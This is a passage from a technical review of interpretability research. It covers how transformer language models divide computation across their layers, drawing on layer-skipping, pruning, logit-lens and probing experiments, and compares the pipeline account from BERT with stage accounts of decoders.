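$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}$$

Suppose a later layer normally adds the vector (3, 4), of length 5, but adds (3, 1) when layer $s$ is skipped. The difference has length 3, so the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6. A value of 0 means that the later layer adds the same vector whether or not layer $s$ runs. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum relative change over all positions and problems.

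They isolated the effect on future tokens by skipping the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measuring the change only after it. In "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens", for instance, they might skip a layer from "Tom" to "boxes" and measure the change at "pens". Any change there must have come from the earlier tokens through attention.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a first-half layer at every position strongly changed what later layers added, while skipping a second-half layer changed it much less. Yet both altered the model's predictions by about the same amount. The late layers therefore matter for the predictions but mostly don't build on each other. In the test on future tokens, skipping second-half layers had almost no effect, except for a few near the very top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers information and may build on intermediate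 results, while the second half refines the probabilities for the current token.

Some of this decline follows from the architecture. In a fixed text, the last layer can't affect any future token, because no attention step comes after it, and the layers just below it can do so only through the few attention steps that remain. But at layer 40 of 80, about half the model could still use what the layer adds, so the architecture alone doesn't explain a sharp drop at that depth.

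### Ten problems and a maximum

Csordás and colleagues used the maximum because a deep computation might need some late layers only rarely. This makes the low values for the second half more convincing, since no position in any problem produced a large effect. But one unusual token can determine a layer's result, so the high values for the first half are less informative.

The small sample weakens the finding about late layers too. If a late layer matters for future tokens in one problem out of 50, a random sample of ten has an 82% chance of including none of those problems. Ten mathematics problems are also weak evidence about long documents, where a model may have to carry information across thousands of tokens.

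A related experiment suggests how much it matters to report a maximum instead of an average. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, copied the weights of one GPT-2 Medium layer over those of another, for all 276 pairs of layers. For the most similar pair, the KL divergence over 100 prompts averaged 0.036 nats, but its maximum was 0.25, almost seven times as high. The rankings of the pairs by average and by maximum were still correlated above 0.92. If the same holds for the skipping test, its ranking of layers is more reliable than its effect sizes.

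Qwen 3 32B, the largest Qwen model, is a clear exception to the description of the first half. It has 64 layers, and they hardly build on information from earlier positions until around layer 40. A single layer then moves most of that information to future tokens. The late layers still have little effect on future tokens.

### Several signs of a change at mid-depth

The researchers also compared the direction of each layer's addition with the direction of the stream it enters:

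$$\cos(a_l + m_l,\; h_l)$$

A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, a negative value suggests that it erases part of it, and a value near 0 suggests that it adds something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the value is near 0 in the first layer, mostly positive in the layers that follow, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It turns positive abruptly around the middle. At about the same depth, logit lens predictions begin to approach the final one, and the layers' additions become much smaller relative to the stream, especially those from attention. The additions grow again only in the last few layers.

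Each of these signs has a weakness. Csordás and colleagues point out that a layer can erase old features and write new ones in the same step, and then the cosine shows only the erasure. The additions tend to shrink relative to the stream anyway, because the stream grows as layers add to it and training usually penalizes the large weights that later layers would need to keep their additions in proportion. The logit lens exaggerates how abruptly predictions form, as the comparison with the tuned lens showed.

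The signs also occur at different depths in other models. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) defined three of the signs numerically and measured them in Qwen 2.5 models. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K, as a percentage of the model's depth.

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Lens divergence falls below half its maximum | Lens shares over 30% of the final top five tokens |
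|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 75 | 82 | 86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 75 | 93 | 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 69 | 88 | 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 73 | 92 | 95 |

In the 32B model, the cosine changes sign at layer 46, but the transition falls at layers 58 and 60 by the lens criteria. The cut-offs are partly arbitrary, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the transition falls at layer 1 by the divergence criterion. Still, "the second half" describes the region only roughly in these models, and, based on the figures, the changes could have more than one cause.

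### Harder problems and deeper models

If a decoder solved a problem by combining intermediate results, the later steps would need later layers, and problems with more steps should shift the model's work upwards. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l \cdot \frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, for example its average effect on later layers at future tokens. They computed the score for problems of varying difficulty from the MATH dataset and for MQuAKE questions that require different numbers of linked facts, with 20 examples for each difficulty level and each number of facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

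The depth score has the same form as the centre of gravity in the BERT studies, and it can also hide small changes. Suppose the importance of a model's layers averages to layer 20 on easy problems. If a hard problem moves 5% of the total importance to layer 60, the score rises only to 22. With 20 examples per level, a shift that small could easily be indistinguishable from noise.

In a separate test on single examples, they replaced one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. On an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B's answer depended on all the input tokens until about the middle layer and hardly depended on them after that. Tokens from later steps of the calculation did not stay important into later layers than tokens from earlier steps. The result was less clear for a question that linked two facts, though replacing vectors in the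 second half of the layers again had little effect.

Hu and colleagues compared three benchmarks of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag, GSM8K and the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. In all four instruction-tuned models, the cosine changed sign three to five layers higher on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, but no higher on AIME than on GSM8K. They also tested versions of the models that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. These versions did not use a larger share of their layers, so their better results probably come from writing more tokens rather than from deeper processing of each one.

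This is compatible with the finding of Gupta and colleagues that some tokens reach the top rank in later layers than others. Their lens shows the layer at which a prediction appears at one position, while the depth score measures which layers supply information to other positions.

Larger models usually have more layers. To test whether the extra layers allow new kinds of computation, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version. The best-matching layers were at the same relative depth, such as layer 7 of 28 and layer 12 of 48. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. Tenney and colleagues described a similar stretching effect between the two sizes of BERT.

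The maps are weaker evidence for this than for the matching itself. Two models that both move gradually from an input token to a prediction would match in this order even if the larger one also computed something new, because the new part could be in whatever the map fails to predict. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. Depth clearly has some value, since across 132 open models, deeper ones scored higher on benchmarks even after the researchers accounted for width.

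Standard transformers can use depth differently. When Csordás and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on arithmetic alone, later steps of a calculation used later layers. This was clearer when the models were not trained to predict the question, which is largely unpredictable. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same data made little difference. Pretraining on ordinary text may therefore partly explain the pattern, although this conclusion rests on inspecting a few examples by hand.

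### What pruning added, and where it stands

Before these tests, the main evidence about late layers came from pruning, which removes layers for good to make a model cheaper to run. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed the block of $n$ neighbouring layers across which the stream changes direction least:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

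The distance is 0 for vectors with the same direction and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. The best block to remove was usually in the upper part of the model, just short of the last layer. After a little fine-tuning to repair the join between the remaining layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed nearly flat until the researchers had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Removing more layers made accuracy drop abruptly to chance.

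At about the same time, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a similar criterion in *ShortGPT*. They scored each layer by how much its output differs from its input and removed the layers with the lowest scores. In both studies, many deep layers seemed to do very little.

Other results from Gromov and colleagues were already evidence against that conclusion. Next-token prediction loss rose steadily with every layer they removed, and in Llama 2 70B, accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell with any amount of pruning. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test with four lettered answers depends only on which letter scores highest, so it can miss damage to the rest of the next-token distribution.

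Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed how the middle layers ran, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They skipped the layers, reversed or shuffled their order, ran them in parallel and averaged the results, or replaced them all with copies of the central layer. Using copies did the most damage, more than skipping the layers, so middle layers are not interchangeable, although they can process each other's output. Shuffling did less damage than skipping, so most layers still contributed something useful in the wrong order.

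When Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers in parallel, most scores fell gradually, but mathematics was again the exception, and performance on GSM8K collapsed. This suggests that mathematics depends more on the order of the layers. The result is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers hardly depend on each other, because that study did find strong dependence among first-half layers. Sun and colleagues always altered some of those layers, since their block was centred on the middle of the stack.

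More recent work has confirmed the loss on mathematics and made it more precise. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then trained them on answers from the unpruned originals. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its accuracy on classification but only 63.4% on tasks that require it to generate text. Even full fine-tuning on GSM8K's own training problems left a large gap:

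| Model | GSM8K before pruning (%) | Best result after pruning and fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4 | 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 | 11.3 |

Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers and gave the models 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, scoring only the first token of the answer so that small errors could not accumulate over a long written solution. Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still caused large drops. Similarly, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that deleting layers hurts this model's performance across more of its depth on mathematics questions than on HellaSwag.

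Some late layers have specific effects. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 of 28 from Qwen 2.5 7B, the model wrote code with many more unbalanced parentheses. A missing parenthesis is an error in the current token, so this fits the claim that late layers act on the current prediction, although balancing parentheses is a more specific task than the word "refining" suggests.

Which layers look redundant also depends on the test. When Garcia used the similarity of representations to choose a layer to remove from Qwen3-8B, the test selected layer 7, and removing it raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 9.6%. A test of how little the output changed when two layers swapped places selected layer 17, and removing that layer raised perplexity by 2.5%. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which the layers that seemed redundant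 in Llama and Qwen models changed with the objective of the test.

### Rival ways to divide the stack

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) divides decoders into three phases that mix, compress and refine information. The boundaries between phases depend on the token that marks the start of a text. Early in the stack, the vector at this token suddenly becomes a thousand or more times longer. Many attention heads then direct most of their attention to this token, which passes on almost no information, so these heads do almost nothing. Near the end, the vectors become more similar in length and attention shifts to nearby positions. On average, the second phase begins at 20% of the depth and the third at 85%.

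They measured compression by the entropy of the matrix that contains all the tokens' vectors, and proved that one very long vector must lower it. If $c$ is the squared length of the first vector divided by the sum of the other squared lengths, the share of the matrix's total squared size that lies along a single direction is at least

$$\frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. With 100 other tokens and a first vector 1,000 times as long as each of them, $c$ is 10,000 and the share is above 99.99% even if $\alpha$ is 0. The same calculation shows a limit of the measure. The entropy would be just as low if the other 100 vectors were completely uncompressed, so it reveals little about how the model represents the words.

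In Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed what the first MLP adds to the opening token. The entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and attention heads stopped concentrating on that token. This is good evidence that the MLP's contribution causes the attention pattern, but it does not show that the layers on either side of a boundary do different jobs.

Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, divide a model's layers into conceptualization, reasoning and textualization stages. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B the same questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. The cosine similarity between the model's representations of a question in two languages rises in the early layers, stays high in the middle and falls at the end, when the model has to answer in a particular language. Conceptualization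 ends at the first inflection point of this curve. They then split the reasoning layers into active ones and "idle" ones, where the residual stream's cosine similarity from one layer to the next exceeds 0.94. The layers above the idle ones form the textualization stage.

For the ProofWriter logic problems, this assigns the first two of Llama's 32 layers to conceptualization and the next 18 to active reasoning. Shao and colleagues tested the stages by storing the weights of one stage at a time at lower precision. On three logic datasets, this hurt Llama most when applied to the active reasoning layers, but that stage has about nine times as many layers as conceptualization, so the test altered more weights. On GSM8K, lowering the precision of the two conceptualization layers hurt most.

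Calling layers "idle" is also hard to defend. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity of the residual stream from one layer to the next is often close to 1 throughout the model, yet skipping those layers changes the predictions. A small change in the direction of a long vector can change which token ranks first.

| Division | What marks the boundaries | Approximate position |
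|---|---|---|
| Two halves | Loss of influence on future tokens; change of sign in the cosine | The middle, or higher in Qwen 2.5 |
| Mix, compress, refine | A very long vector at the opening token appears and later loses its dominance | 20% and 85% of the depth |
| Conceptualization, reasoning, textualization | Similarity across languages; similarity between neighbouring layers | After layer 2 and in the upper layers of Llama 3 8B |
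| Detokenization, feature building, forming a prediction, output sharpening | Damage from deletion, lens predictions and types of neurons | The first layers, the middle and the last layers |

Most of these divisions are compatible because they describe different properties of the same layers. The two halves roughly group the four stages into pairs. Detokenization and feature building supply information that later tokens can use, whereas forming and sharpening a prediction act on the current token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found a change near the middle. In larger models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions, measured with the logit lens, stays mostly flat until 40–60% of the depth and then rises. They did not count this as a boundary because nothing happens to the opening token there.

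Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe mixing between tokens as halted after the first phase, but skipping layers up to the middle still affects future tokens. This apparent conflict may arise because they measure mixing by how widely a head spreads its attention. A head that attends to a single informative word scores 0 on this measure but still moves information, as in factual recall.

Shao and colleagues hypothesize that harder tasks leave fewer layers idle, but Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found no steady increase in the depth that models use as tasks get harder. Running all three measures on the same model and the same set of problems, graded by difficulty, would test the hypothesis directly.

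### Models that reuse their layers

A looped model runs a block of layers several times with the same weights, so a layer's position in the block doesn't determine its distance from the input. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four such models by measuring how widely attention spreads, training probes and applying the logit lens at every step.

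In most cases, the stages repeated within each pass. Ouro 1.4B was trained with loops from the start, and its attention pattern in each pass resembled the pattern across the full depth of a Llama model. In its later passes, the early layers turned a nearly finished prediction back into a form that the lens decodes less well, and the upper layers then formed a prediction again. Stages that repeat this way don't depend on how many layers the model has already run.

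The exception was Huginn-0125, whose attention pattern did not match that of any known ordinary model. It normalizes the stream in every layer, which prevents the very long vectors that normally accompany the phases. Probes on Huginn still improved considerably over about its first ten passes, so it benefits from the added depth without showing the usual pattern.

The stages can also break down when a looped model runs for more passes than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small looped models with up to 16 passes and varied how strongly each pass carries over the previous state. With a carry-over factor of 0.25, the stages stayed the same for up to 128 passes, but with a factor of 1, the stream kept growing, the stages drifted and predictions got worse.

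These experiments support the idea that training tends to produce an ordered sequence of functions. They don't test the claim about the second half, because Blayney and colleagues did not skip layers and measure the effect on future tokens. In a looped model, the next pass can also use what the upper layers add, so those layers have more opportunity to affect other positions.

### Models of proteins

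*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the skipping test to 26 protein models from seven families, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. Some of these models predict the next amino acid, and others fill in masked ones. The models that fill in masked amino acids have no future tokens in the usual sense, so the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at masked positions where they had not skipped it.

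In most families, skipping late layers had little effect on later computation at other positions. In ESM2, a family of masked protein models, the contrast between early and late layers was already visible at 35 million parameters and grew with model size. The pattern therefore doesn't require causal attention. It doesn't require a large vocabulary either, since these models choose among only about 20 amino acids. This makes it less likely that late layers in language models have so little effect on other positions only because they must fit probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens.

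The models that don't predict from left to right also had a region of early layers where skipping had weak effects, which the decoders generally lacked. ESM3 departed furthest from the usual pattern. Skipping layers in its first half had relatively little effect, and its accuracy at predicting the consequences of mutations hardly improved over the first 60% of the stack. ESM3 can take both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure as input, and its vectors for the two were very similar over the same 60% of layers, then diverged. Siji and colleagues suggest that ESM3 uses its early layers to bring the two inputs into a common form and does most of its other processing later. DPLM2 also combines sequence and structure but showed no such division between early and later layers, so having two kinds of input is not enough to produce it.

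## Decoders probed for grammar, encoders with layers removed

Siji and colleagues ran the same skipping test on two kinds of protein model, those that predict from left to right and those that fill in blanks, to compare them directly. The two accounts of language models can't be compared this way, because the pipeline claim comes from probes on BERT, an encoder, while the stage claim comes mostly from deleting layers in decoders and reading out their provisional predictions. Any difference between the accounts could therefore come from the method or the kind of model. A few studies help separate these causes by probing decoders for grammar or removing layers from encoders.

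### Word identity fades, inflection stays

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including BERT, GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, for the lemma and inflection of single words. The lemma is the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, and the inflection is the grammatical form that "walked" and "jumped" share. Using annotated sentences in six languages, they trained separate probes on the residual stream after each layer.

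A linear probe identified 80–100% of lemmas in the first layers, but its accuracy declined towards the last layer. The steepest decline in English was in DeBERTa V3 Large, a 24-layer encoder, from 90% to 30%. In Pythia 6.9B, accuracy fell much less. In Turkish, which builds words from chains of suffixes, it fell from 95% to 25%. Accuracy for inflection hardly changed with depth, staying at 90–100% in English, German, French and Russian, and at 85–92% in Turkish.

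The flat curve depends partly on the probe. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, reached only 65–90% accuracy on inflection and did worse in deeper layers. When probes predicted the lemma from attention outputs, their accuracy fell in the middle layers and then partly recovered. It fell less when they used the stream. Some of the lexical information in the middle of the stream may therefore be left over from lower layers.

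Li and Subramani at first described lexical information as increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers, because an MLP probe lost less accuracy with depth than the linear one. But the MLP compressed each vector to 64 hidden units before choosing among thousands of lemmas, so it wasn't simply a more powerful version of the linear probe. In the multilingual comparison, the linear probe was 20 to 50 points better on lemmas, with the largest lead in the early layers. The shrinking lead may only mean that the linear probe had more accuracy to lose. In the abstract of the conference version, Li and Subramani (2026) say only that lexical identity weakens with depth.

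They also compared the probes with control tasks that give each word a random label. Accuracy on inflection was 40 to 60 points higher than on the control, but for lemmas the difference was close to zero. They conclude that the lemma probes memorize. This control is not very informative for lemmas, though, because a lemma is itself nearly an arbitrary label for a word, which makes the real task almost the same as the control task.

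Li and Subramani also found that some models compress their middle layers drastically. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one principal component accounts for at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer, whereas the same share takes 2,051 components in Llama 3.1 8B. This may have little to do with grammar, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one very long vector at the opening token is enough to produce such compression. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special marker at the start of a text, and the long vector falls on that marker. Qwen's tokenizer doesn't, so the long vector may fall on the first word, which could be one of the words in the test.

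### Whether a flat curve fits a pipeline

A flat curve for inflection is compatible with the pipeline claim but doesn't support it. It is compatible because the tags in a classical pipeline remain available to every later program, so a probe should still find them near the top. It doesn't support the claim because it has no rise to indicate the layer where inflection is processed. "Walked" ends in "-ed" in every sentence, so a probe can often label it correctly before attention has added any context.

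The expected layer, which is the average of the layer numbers weighted by the gain at each layer, is almost meaningless in such a case. Suppose a cumulative probe scores 95.0% from the embeddings up to layer 19 and 95.2% from layer 20 onwards. The expected layer is then 20 because of a gain of 0.2 points.

Averaging the layer numbers, weighted by accuracy, would give an order, but only because word identity is lost in later layers. Suppose that lemma accuracy in a 24-layer model falls in a straight line from 90% to 30%, while inflection accuracy stays at 95%. The weighted average is then layer 10.4 for lemmas and layer 12.5 for inflection, so words seem to come about two layers before grammar, even though grammar is equally easy to read at every layer.

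Words with ambiguous forms would be a better test. "Put", for example, can be present or past tense, and only the context shows which. Li and Subramani say they did not examine such forms separately. Kunz and Kuhlmann made a similar separation in BERT, scoring usual and unusual part-of-speech tags separately.

Li and Subramani also tested whether they could change the inflection in the stream. They added a steering vector, a direction associated with a particular inflection, and measured the change in the probe's prediction. The average change was 0.9–1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it dropped to 0.6–0.7 in some layers of the Qwen 2.5 models. This is weak evidence that the models use inflection, because a probe that reads a direction will respond when someone adds to that direction, and they did not measure whether the model's output changed.

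### The other steps of the pipeline in decoders

Inflection belongs to the earliest stage of the pipeline, so probing for it can't show whether decoders follow the rest of the order. In a later version of their preprint, retitled *Echoes of BERT*, Li and Subramani added a comparison of eight linguistic tasks in English. They reported that the hierarchy persists in modern models, with parts of speech and dependencies in early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle, and coreference and relations later. They found this order in BERT, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. The 2026 conference version returned to *Model Internal Sleuthing* as its main title, and its abstract covers only lexical identity and inflection.

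If the order holds in decoders, it can't depend on BERT's training task or on access to the words on both sides. But the objections to the BERT result would still apply. Coreference depends on more distant words than tagging does, whatever the model, so a decoder comparison would also need the control for context length that Slobodkin and colleagues applied to BERT.

A decoder's vector at a word depends only on that word and the words before it. In "The old man the boats", only the later words reveal that "man" is a verb, so the vector at "man" can't contain that information. A probe there can only measure how early in its layers the model works out what the text so far determines. This is less of a problem for tasks with two spans, because the probe also receives the vector of the later span, which may contain information about both spans.

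*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that language models process syntax before semantics, but confirms it only in part. The study averages the vectors of sentences that share a syntactic structure, so their different meanings should largely cancel out, leaving an estimate of their shared syntax. With this and other linear methods, it finds that syntax and semantics are partly separate. However, sentences with the same structure usually also have similar lengths and function words, so the average may contain these features too.

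### What survives when an encoder loses its upper layers

*On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) applied the decoder method to encoders. The researchers removed layers from BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet in several ways, fine-tuned the shortened models, and tested them on GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging a sentence's sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. They could shrink the models by up to 40% while keeping up to 98% of their performance. In BERT-base, 40% of the layers would be about five of the 12, while removing 40% of the parameters would take about six layers, because the embeddings contain about a fifth of the parameters.

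The lower layers mattered most. The shortened models did about as well as distilled models of similar size, which are trained to imitate a larger model. So most of what these tasks need is either available in the lower layers or easy for them to learn during fine-tuning.

The differences between tasks are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the pipeline claim. Paraphrase detection and sentence similarity were among the more robust tasks when layers were removed. Both compare the meanings of two sentences, so they should have suffered most if BERT worked out meaning mainly in its upper layers. These tasks may allow a shortcut, because two sentences with nearly the same words usually mean nearly the same thing. Such shortcuts would also fit the BERT-large results of Tenney and colleagues, where most of the gains in probe scores came in the early layers.

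GLUE does not test the steps of the pipeline separately, so the experiment can't show whether coreference suffers more than tagging when upper layers are removed. Fine-tuning also complicates the interpretation, because a lower layer that contributed nothing to a task in the original model may learn to contribute after the removal. Lad and colleagues did not retrain their decoders after deleting layers, so their losses are not comparable with those in this experiment.

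The two experiments also differ in what the last layers have to do. After deletion, a decoder still has to predict the next token through its original unembedding, while an encoder fine-tuned for GLUE gets a new classifier and no longer has to predict masked words. If BERT's top layers mainly prepare its vectors for word prediction, as de Vries and colleagues suggested, removing them lowers GLUE scores only slightly because GLUE doesn't need that preparation. Good GLUE results without the upper layers therefore don't show that those layers did nothing in the original model.

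### What the training task does to the input token

To isolate the effect of the training task, researchers need models that are otherwise similar, which are hard to find among published models. *Where meaning lives*, for example, compares five encoders of 304 to 570 million parameters with five decoders of 14 to 32 billion. The smallest decoder is about 25 times the size of the largest encoder, so size alone could explain a difference between the groups.

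*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) instead trained otherwise similar transformers to predict masked words, predict next tokens or translate. The researchers estimated the mutual information between each layer's vectors and the input token at the same position. They clustered similar vectors to make this estimate, so it reflects their coarse arrangement. The exact mutual information could stay constant across layers, as Pimentel and colleagues argued, while this estimate falls.

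In the next-token model, information about the input token faded from the bottom layer to the top as information about the next token formed. In the masked model, the vectors first took in context and partly lost the token's identity, which the top layers then recovered. The encoder of a translation model passes its vectors to a separate decoder and predicts no word at its own positions, so training does not push its top layers to represent either the input token or the next one.

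The output step explains why a decoder's last layers must turn towards the next token. GPT-2 uses the same vectors $u_t$ for embedding and unembedding. If we leave out position and normalization, the stream at "bank" therefore starts as $u_{\text{bank}}$. In "The bank was muddy", the model can rank "was" above "bank" only if

$$h_L \cdot u_{\text{was}} > h_L \cdot u_{\text{bank}}$$

where $h_L$ is the stream after the last layer. Suppose that the product of $u_{\text{bank}}$ with itself is 9 and its product with $u_{\text{was}}$ is 0. Without any layers, the model would predict another "bank". To change this, the additions from all the layers must satisfy

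$$(h_L - h_0)\cdot(u_{\text{was}} - u_{\text{bank}}) > 9$$

The layers can do this by strengthening "was", by weakening "bank", or both.

An early layer could in principle make the whole change, but attention heads at "was" and "muddy" may still need the identity of the earlier word, "bank", which they read from the stream at its position. Fewer attention steps remain above a higher layer, so discarding information about the current token does less harm as depth increases. This also fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that late layers have little effect on future tokens.

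BERT's training gives its last layers a different target. The model has to work out masked words from the context, but other tokens it has to predict are still visible. Some of these are random replacements, so BERT can't simply copy what it sees, though it has a reason to keep the visible token as a candidate. That could explain why a masked model first makes its vectors more general and then recovers the token.

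DeBERTa V3 is an exception among the encoders Li and Subramani studied. Its developers trained it to detect replaced tokens, as in ELECTRA, so its last layer has to classify each token as original or replaced rather than predict its identity. This may be why its lemma accuracy on English fell further than any other model's. Fayyaz and colleagues likewise attributed a difference in depth between BERT and ELECTRA to their training tasks. What the last layer must output therefore matters more here than whether the model is an encoder or a decoder.

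Li and Subramani also probed OLMo 2 and Pythia at several points in training. Accuracy for lemmas peaked early and then declined slowly, while accuracy for inflection stayed high. We would expect this if a decoder gradually learns to replace information about word identity with information about the next token. Information about inflection may remain because it helps predict that token. After "the dogs", for instance, the right verb form depends on the noun being plural.

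### The two accounts premise by premise

| Question | Pipeline claim about BERT | Stage claim about decoders |
|---|---|---|
| What is in order? | Linguistic labels, from parts of speech to coreference | Functions, from joining word pieces to adjusting the output |
| Over which tokens? | Annotated spans, with context from both sides | Running text, with context only from the left |
| By what measure? | Probe scores, often reduced to an average layer | Changes in the output after deletion, lens predictions, and neuron weights |
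| With what causal test? | Removing a property and measuring word prediction | Deleting, swapping or patching layers and measuring the output or a word's vector |

Because of the first difference, both orders can hold across the same layers. A label can stay readable long after the model has computed it, whereas a stage is supposed to end when another function takes over. If a probe finds coreference most easily at layer 20 of a 32-layer decoder, that layer could be building features, forming a prediction, or only passing on what layer 12 added.

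The choice of tokens affects both accounts. A pipeline score covers only the words annotators marked for a given task, which differ between tasks. Lad and colleagues average across a million tokens, although the last token of a split word and the last token of a prompt may be at different stages in the same layer. In a decoder, the label at a position describes the current word, while the prediction is for the next one.

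Probing and deletion can also rank layers differently. Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer without harming word prediction, although a probe reads that information easily. When deleting a decoder layer changes the output, we can't tell from the size of the change which linguistic property, if any, the model has lost. An experiment could combine the two methods by skipping a layer without retraining and then probing the remaining layers for several properties with matched context lengths. Running it on both encoders and decoders could show whether the same layers supply tags, semantic roles and coreference in both.

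The causal evidence is also uneven. Busigin and Pinter directly tested one stage, how Llama 2 joins word pieces, by exchanging attention and MLP outputs. The removal experiments on BERT measured word prediction, but the strongest version of the pipeline claim is about later steps such as coreference.

Studies rarely apply the tests used on one type of model to the other, perhaps partly because researchers believe encoders are better suited to linguistic tests. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* limits its downstream experiments to BERT partly because encoders' tasks are more closed-ended, while decoders are better suited to open-ended reasoning. But the probe determines the task as much as the model does. Li and Subramani could use a probe to identify a word's inflection from Llama 3.1's representations just as they could from BERT's.

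### An artificial grammar with ambiguous trees

Neither account explains why training would produce an order. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied this with an artificial grammar whose statistics can be calculated. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. Each rule replaces one symbol with two or three symbols from the level below, so a finished sentence has 8 to 27 tokens. Small GPT-2-style models had to predict the last token of a sentence from all the tokens before it.

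The grammar is ambiguous because a quarter of all possible pairs and triples are grammatical. Three neighbouring tokens may come from one rule for triples, or they may match one by accident. Similarly, in the English sentence "I saw him with the binoculars", either person may have the binoculars, and each reading has a different parse tree.

A standard method for such grammars, the inside-outside algorithm, makes two passes. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens. For each stretch of text and each possible hidden symbol $z$, it computes

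$$P(\text{tokens in the stretch} \mid z)$$

The outside pass then works downwards and uses the rest of the sentence to correct the local guesses:

$$P(\text{tokens outside the stretch},\, z)$$

For the missing last token, the best possible prediction is the outside value of each candidate divided by the sum over all eight candidates.

The models learned in steps that Parley could link to calculated values of the loss. Guessing among eight tokens gives a loss of $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats. If the model knew that the last three tokens formed a triple, the previous two would leave about two candidates on average, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Before it can tell triples from pairs, the loss is approximately

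$$\ln 2 + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)\ln 2 \approx 1.21$$

The models first settled near this higher value. They reached the lower value when a probe could identify the hidden symbol above the second-to-last triple, which helps show where the last triple starts. The loss dropped further as probes could identify more abstract symbols that cover longer stretches.

In fully trained models with 6 and 12 layers, the most abstract of the three hidden symbols that Parley probed became readable from around the middle layer, and probes for the missing token kept improving through the second half. Early in training, when the model relied only on neighbouring tokens, the first few layers were enough. The middle of the 12-layer model is layer 6 rather than layer 3, so the model spread its computation over the available layers, as in the stretching effect between the two sizes of BERT.

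Models trained on only one tree shape did not divide into halves. In a three-layer model, each layer made available the best prediction for one more level of the grammar. Parley attributes the difference to ambiguity, which forces a model to work out the tree before it can settle on a prediction. But the models also differ in their number of layers, because three-layer models never fully learned the ambiguous version. A six-layer model trained on one tree shape would be a better comparison.

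The experiment reproduces part of both accounts in one model. Abstract structure builds up from local information, as the pipeline claim suggests, and the prediction forms afterwards, as in the stage claim. However, the hidden symbols do not correspond to parts of speech, entities or coreference, and the grammar has no word pieces to join. Parley probed for the hidden symbols but did not intervene on them, so the link between them and the prediction rests on both appearing at the same points in training.

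Token position also matters. Parley read the most abstract symbol at the ninth token, where its stretch ends, and the prediction at the 26th. Training scored only the 26th position, so the model never had to predict the tenth token from the vector at the ninth. An ordinary decoder must make a prediction at every position, so its training can favor replacing abstract information about the current text with information about the next token in the upper layers. Training the same models to predict every token would show whether the most abstract symbol remains readable in their upper layers.
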